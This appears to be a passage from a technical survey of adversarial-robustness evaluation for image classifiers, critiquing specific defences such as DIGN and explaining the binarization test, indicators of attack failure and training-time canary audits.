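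The defence had 86.8% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 76.6% under the Rand version of AutoAttack with 20 draws, 76.1% under 100 steps of PGD with five draws, and 81.8% under Square Attack. Habibi and colleagues take the higher accuracy under Square Attack as a good sign, since a gradient-free attack should do worse than a gradient attack. But random outputs interfere with Square Attack, and the team mentions no averaging over draws to reduce this effect. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that such averaging also helps query-based attacks.

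Habibi and colleagues' transfer results, however, suggest that the defence obfuscates gradients. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones under both norms, which is one of the five warning signs. Under ℓ∞, adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.6%, six points lower than AutoAttack did. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, transferred examples reduced accuracy to 78.5%, compared with 82.1% for PGD. The paper acknowledges the ℓ∞ result and says that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

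Predictive training also appears to help much less under transfer, adding only 3.5 points compared with 11.7 under AutoAttack. The same kind of network without that training kept 65.0% under AutoAttack and 67.1% under transfer, so AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as is normal.

Habibi and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps but not the number of draws, so their results don't show whether five or 20 draws were enough. The randomness may not be the main problem, however, because a version with fixed starting positions, trained with slightly different settings, kept 76.8%. Something else may be obstructing the gradients, and EOT would not remove it. The fixed version would be better to attack, because the evaluator could run the full AutoAttack, including Square Attack, instead of the two-attack Rand version.

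There are two further reasons for caution. Two of the extra training runs had identical listed settings but kept 75.9% and 30.1%. Habibi and colleagues also compare their defence with a figure of 71.3% for the diffusion-based DiffPure, although *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) had already reduced DiffPure to 46.8% using PGD with EOT.

### DIGN

*DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) starts with an adversarially trained network and freezes it. It then inserts tiny networks that adjust the input to each activation function, and trains only these, using adversarial examples and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the image. After training, it adds 50 passes of a bilateral filter, which blends each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 79.6%, only slightly below the 82.3% on clean images. The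 original network reached 50.3% under PGD.

Before adding the filter, they did repeat the draw, and measured the gradient's cosine similarity at 100 images with 32 draws each. The last two columns of the table come from applying the formula above to their averages.

| Network | Similarity between two draws | Accuracy of a 20-draw average (cosine) | Draws needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the frozen network | 0.429 | 0.97 | 6 |
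| Noise and new parts trained together from scratch | 0.507 | 0.98 | 5 |
| DIGN, unfiltered | 0.00095 | 0.14 | about 4,500 |

The average absolute similarity in DIGN was 0.020, close to the 0.014 expected of unrelated random directions in 3,072 dimensions. Ye and colleagues present this divergence as a strength, but it also means that their main attack, with 20 draws per step, estimated the gradient very poorly each time. PGD still recovers some information by combining many steps. The attack used in training averaged only four draws, so the inserted networks may have learned to make the gradients diverge instead of removing adversarial examples.

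Cosine similarity cannot settle this because it ignores the gradients' lengths. If the average gradient is short in absolute terms, a small shared perturbation has little effect, and the defence may be sound near the image. Ye and colleagues could have estimated that length from the same data, since the average inner product of two independent gradients equals the squared length of the average gradient.

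Without the filter, accuracy under PGD fell from 74.9% with five draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. The curve had not levelled off, since accuracy was still falling when the number of draws rose by only 50% in the last step. With the filter, accuracy hardly changed after ten draws and was still 79.7% at 30, which Ye and colleagues interpreted as stability.

Their other attacks suggest that the filter's gradient was a poor guide. One used BPDA, switching off the noise and treating the filter as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. It used one gradient per step, compared with PGD's 20, but left 75.8%, nearly four points less than PGD. Square Attack, with each score averaged over 20 draws, left 75.7%. That attack used far more computation than PGD, but a 100-step gradient attack with a better loss still left 78.3%. Averaging cannot correct a gradient that is misleading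 on every draw, which would explain why extra draws made little difference.

BaRT, an earlier defence that applies many random changes to an image, also had nearly orthogonal gradients from one PGD step to the next. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that BaRT had looked too robust because its designers tested it with an approximate gradient, and that exact gradients gave a stronger attack. In DIGN the approximate gradient worked better than the exact one, so an evaluator needs to try both.

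The ℓ2 results are even stranger. PGD with a budget of 0.5 reduced the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 82.2% to 58.2%, but DIGN's only from 82.3% to 82.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DIGN had 42.30% accuracy on clean images and 42.32% under attack. An attack with no measurable effect provides very little evidence about a defence, and Ye and colleagues report no test with a larger budget to show that the attack works at all.

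Switching off the noise in the unfiltered version reduced accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.0% to 37.4%, below the original network's 47.0%. PNI showed the same pattern. Adversarial examples exist when the noise is off, but it isn't known how many still work when it is turned back on. An attack could start from those examples, keep BPDA's approximation for the filter, and average over hundreds or thousands of noise draws at each step. Ye and colleagues tried the approximation and the averaging, but not together.

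## Planting adversarial examples and using a random attack as the yardstick: the binarization test

An evaluator who doubts an attack, such as the ℓ2 attack that barely affected DIGN, can run it on a version of the defence known to have adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed the binarization test for this purpose in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The test turns the defended model into a two-class model and plants an adversarial example near each image. If the attack can't find the planted examples, its failure on the original model is no evidence of robustness.

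They compare the evaluation of a defence to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty step, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, an attack that fails the test discredits the evaluation, but the defence may still be good.

### How the test plants an adversarial example

Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, and a readout, a final linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the defence's feature extractor and replaces the readout. For each test image, the evaluator takes these steps:

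1. Draw many random points inside the ε-ball and put them in one class, together with the clean image.
2. Draw one or more random points on the surface of the ball and put them in a second class.
3. Run all the points through the feature extractor.
4. Train a linear readout that separates the two classes of features without any errors.
5. Attack the new model from the clean image, using the original evaluation's attack and budget.

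The new model puts the clean image in the first class and the surface point in the second, so the surface point is an adversarial example within the budget. If the attack finds no adversarial example, the attack has failed. An adversarial example is guaranteed only if the model separates the two classes perfectly, so the evaluator has to skip any image for which training doesn't achieve this. Zimmermann and colleagues had to skip only a few images, all with the same randomised defence.

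They ran the test on 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and they set the pass mark at 0.95. For most defences they drew 999 inner points and planted a single point at a random corner of the box. They also rescaled the new readout so that its scores had the same range as the original's, because smaller scores would have concealed rounding problems like those of the ballot classifiers.

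Some defences need a modified test. Zimmermann and colleagues trained several two-class readouts for a defence that combines several readouts. They kept two prototypes for another defence, which assigns an image to the nearest of its fixed class prototypes. They expect adapting the test to be harder or even impossible for some other designs, such as classifiers based on generative models. The attack may need changes too. For example, AutoAttack cannot run unaltered on a two-class model because of its DLR loss.

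### The random attack success rate

A high test score is weak evidence of a strong attack if the planted examples are easy to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also attack the two-class model with random points from the ε-ball, using about as many points as the original attack makes queries. The random attack success rate is the share of images for which the model misclassifies at least one of these points. Their experiments used 400 points per image, half from inside the ε-ball and half from its corners.

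An attack passes if it succeeds on nearly every image while the random attack rarely does. If both succeed on nearly every image, the test is so easy that it can't separate good attacks from bad ones. If the attack falls well short of a perfect score and the random attack does as well or better, that is strong evidence that the attack is weak, because its gradients have given it no advantage over guessing. If both fail, the planted examples may be too hard to find, so the evaluator should make the test easier and run it again.

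Passing is necessary but not sufficient. The adversarial examples in the original model may be harder to reach than the planted ones.

### How the boundary's position sets the difficulty

Many linear readouts can separate the two classes perfectly, but they differ in where they put the decision boundary between the inner points and the planted one. Moving the boundary closer to the planted point shrinks the region that counts as adversarial, which makes the test harder.

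As a made-up example, suppose the features are the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and the readout measures how closely a perturbation matches the planted one. The clean image scores 0 and the planted point scores 1. The inner points all score close to 0, with the highest of 999 at about 0.03. Let κ be the boundary's position between that highest inner point (κ = 0) and the planted point (κ = 1). (The paper's definition of κ seems to describe the reverse scale, but its remark that a larger κ brings the boundary closer to the planted point fits this one.) An attack that moves every pixel value by the full budget scores 1 if it gets every direction right and 0.8 if it gets 90% of them right.

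| κ | Chance of a hit in 200 random corners | Attack with all directions right | Attack with 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.05 | 0.08% | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.5 | practically zero | succeeds | succeeds |
| 0.9 | practically zero | succeeds | fails |
| 0.999 | practically zero | succeeds | fails |

The test is worthless at κ = 0 because guessing passes it, but at κ = 0.9 it fails an attack that might be good enough to break the original defence. Zimmermann and colleagues used κ = 0.999, which may be less severe than it looks here because the features of a real network respond to noise in more complicated ways.

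They measured the effect of κ on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, which restricts the network's hidden features. Accuracy on the original model was 32.32% under the designers' PGD attack, 8.16% under APGD and 0.71% under FAB. As the boundary moved towards the planted point, PGD, APGD and the random attack all succeeded less often on the two-class model, while FAB still succeeded every time. FAB was thus the strongest attack on both the original defence and the test, though this comparison covers only one defence.

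The test gets harder with more inner points and easier with more planted points. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack's score with the random attack's. This leaves a lot of freedom to designers who want their attack to pass, so they should report the random attack's success rate along with their attack's score.

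### Thirteen published evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, including thermometer encoding, k-WTA, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation. Other researchers had already broken 11 of them. The original attacks scored below 0.95 on 11 of the 13, including the two that nobody had yet broken.

One of the unbroken defences was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues then found an error in how the evaluation code handled batch normalisation. This operation rescales the values inside a network, using averages from the current batch of images during training and stored averages afterwards. The code had not frozen these averages, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. Freezing them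 and increasing the PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0 and cut robust accuracy to at most 1%.

The original robustness figure was thus at least partly due to a coding error, and a low test score alone is not proof of obfuscated gradients. Zimmermann and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much the extra steps contributed.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. The first concerned a defence by Sen and colleagues that combines networks of different numerical precision. The attack used in the evaluation tried to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the true class. If the model mistook a cat for a dog, the attack could correct the mistake and raise the measured accuracy. In the binarization test the model is always right about the clean image, so the predicted and true classes are the same and the error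 has no effect. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a unit test in software, which checks one component by itself and can't detect that another part of the program calls it with the wrong input.

The second miss was Feature Scatter, by Zhang and Wang. The original attack passed, but the random attack also succeeded on more than 75% of images, even with 9,999 inner points instead of 999. Such a pass is inconclusive under the test's rules, so an evaluator who looked at both results would not have relied on it.

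Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that many more inner points might make the test hard enough. The test may also be too easy because the planted point differs from the inner points in size as well as direction. A corner perturbation is about 1.8 times as long, in ℓ2 distance, as a typical perturbation drawn from inside the box. If the features mainly reflect how much noise an image contains, the readout can separate the classes by the amount of noise, and many other random corners will cross the boundary too. Zimmermann and colleagues found that adding corners made the random attack much more successful, which fits this explanation. If it is right, putting some random corners in the first class would help more than adding inner points.

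All 13 original evaluations had flaws, so they cannot show how often the test would fail a sound one. The improved attacks that broke the defences can partly substitute for sound evaluations. Nine of them passed the test and four failed, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that the improved attacks pass. Zimmermann and colleagues think these four attacks still miss some adversarial examples, even though they were good enough to break the defences. One of the four was an attack from AutoAttack on the Adversarial Interpolation defence, which may therefore be even less robust than AutoAttack suggested.

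### Two tests for defences with detectors

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. In the regular version of the test, the evaluator redraws the planted point until the detector accepts it. The attack must then find a point that changes the class and that the detector accepts.

An attack that ignores the detector might still pass if the detector rarely flags points in the new two-class problem. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector must reject the planted point and the attack must find a point that both changes the class and triggers the detector.

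Passing both tests is hard for an attack that ignores the detector. Suppose the detector rejects the same share $q$ of the attack's points in both tests. The attack can then score at most $1-q$ on the regular test and $q$ on the inverted one. These scores add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or lower.

The results for the second unbroken defence, a detector by Yang and colleagues, fit this limit. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted test, a total of 0.89. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a version of PGD that also made the attacked image's features resemble those of a normal image. Their attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

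### Indicators that watch the attack itself

The binarization test detects a weak attack but doesn't explain the weakness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, took a different approach and looked for symptoms while a gradient attack runs on the unmodified defence. They defined six indicators, each linked to a suggested repair:

- *Unavailable gradients*: the gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it.
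- *Unstable predictions*: the loss changes a lot under tiny random perturbations.
- *Silent success*: the attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a point that isn't one.
- *Incomplete optimisation*: the attack is still making progress when it stops.
- *Transfer failure*: the attack fools a substitute model but not the defence.
- *Unconstrained attack failure*: the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

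The second indicator is a stability test. It draws $s$ random perturbations $\delta_j$ and averages the relative change in the loss:

$$V(x)=\min\left(\frac1s\sum_{j=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L(x)-L(x+\delta_j)}{L(x)}\right|,\;1\right).$$

With 100 perturbations per image, $V$ averaged 0.41 for k-WTA and 1.00 for a defence that randomly transforms its input, compared with 0.02 for an undefended network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one. Pintor and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1, but raising it to as much as 0.3 would still have separated the two groups. They describe the perturbations as coming from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.001, but their pseudocode changes each pixel by up to 0.0005, which typically moves a CIFAR-10 image about 16 times as far. Anyone reusing the threshold should check which version the code runs.

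$V$ measures the loss and not its gradient, so it misses flat losses and smooth losses whose slope leads the attack in the wrong direction. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network to give such extreme scores that its gradients vanish. It had a $V$ of 0.00 and was detected by the first indicator instead.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences with flawed evaluations, made the suggested repairs and measured robust accuracy again on 100 images per defence.

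| Defence | Original accuracy | After repairs | Indicators in the original evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-WTA | 67% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
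| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Detector based on local changes in the decision | 77% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression with a misleading output layer | at least 74% | 1% or less | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

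The k-WTA result shows that the indicators can also help after an attack has been repaired. The improved attack averaged over 2,000 noisy samples and reduced accuracy to 9%, but two of the indicators were still active, so it was probably still missing some adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues had already found more by using ten times as many samples.

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). It affected 23% of images in the k-WTA evaluation.

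The sixth indicator is probably too sensitive. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six published robust models, using ten images and no limit on perturbation size. The attack failed on two to five images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They treat a failure on even one image as a sign of an unreliable evaluation, so they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. But an unlimited attack can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack with a budget of 8/255 never enters. Such a failure justifies trying another loss, but it doesn't show that the limited attack missed an adversarial example inside the ε-ball.

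They also warn that an evaluation with no active indicators may still be wrong, just as a program that passes its tests may still have bugs. The indicators help find the cause of a failure, but they apply only to gradient attacks. The binarization test works with any attack, including those that use only the predicted label, but it requires a new readout for every image. Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU hours, or roughly 190 per defence.

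### Checks in recent papers

Evaluators still need to test even standard attacks. Boytsov et al. (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small trained network in front of each classifier in a randomised ensemble. The ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

Designers of defences don't appear to use the binarization test or the indicators routinely, and mostly still rely on the 2018 warning signs and similar comparisons. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes a defence for networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, reports passing all five signs. For the random-sampling sign, it argues that gradient attacks do find adversarial examples, which is much the same inadequate argument that the designers of PNI made. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes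 for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests its defence with larger budgets, more PGD steps and random starts, and concludes that the defence has no obfuscated gradients.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA on models that classify an input by its similarity to training examples. SPSA was the weaker attack on all but one type of model, which the paper cites as evidence that the other types had no gradient masking. But SPSA used only 16 random draws per step for most models. On a linear model with 784 equally weighted pixels, 16 draws would give the right direction for only about 56% of the pixels. An attack this weak will lose to PGD unless PGD's gradients are almost useless. The one exception is therefore convincing evidence of gradient masking, but the other results are only weak evidence that it was absent.

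The indicators have had some use outside defence papers. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used them to check PGD attacks on networks of different sizes. They found no known failure in the attacks and concluded that larger networks really were more robust. Five of the researchers had also worked on the indicators.

A newer method plants mislabelled training examples instead of adversarial ones. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave a small share of the training images a wrong label and trained the defence as usual. They then used PGD to look for small perturbations that restored the right label on images for which the model had learned the wrong one. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 1% of the labels changed and a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded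 on 91.10% of these images. Ordinary attacks on correctly classified images succeeded 36.82% of the time.

Some of that gap is expected, because Jung and Szyller chose training images that already seemed close to a decision boundary. Their method also can't replace the binarization test as a check on the attack, because they don't guarantee that a suitable perturbation exists for each image. If PGD finds none, either the model is robust around that image or PGD is too weak.
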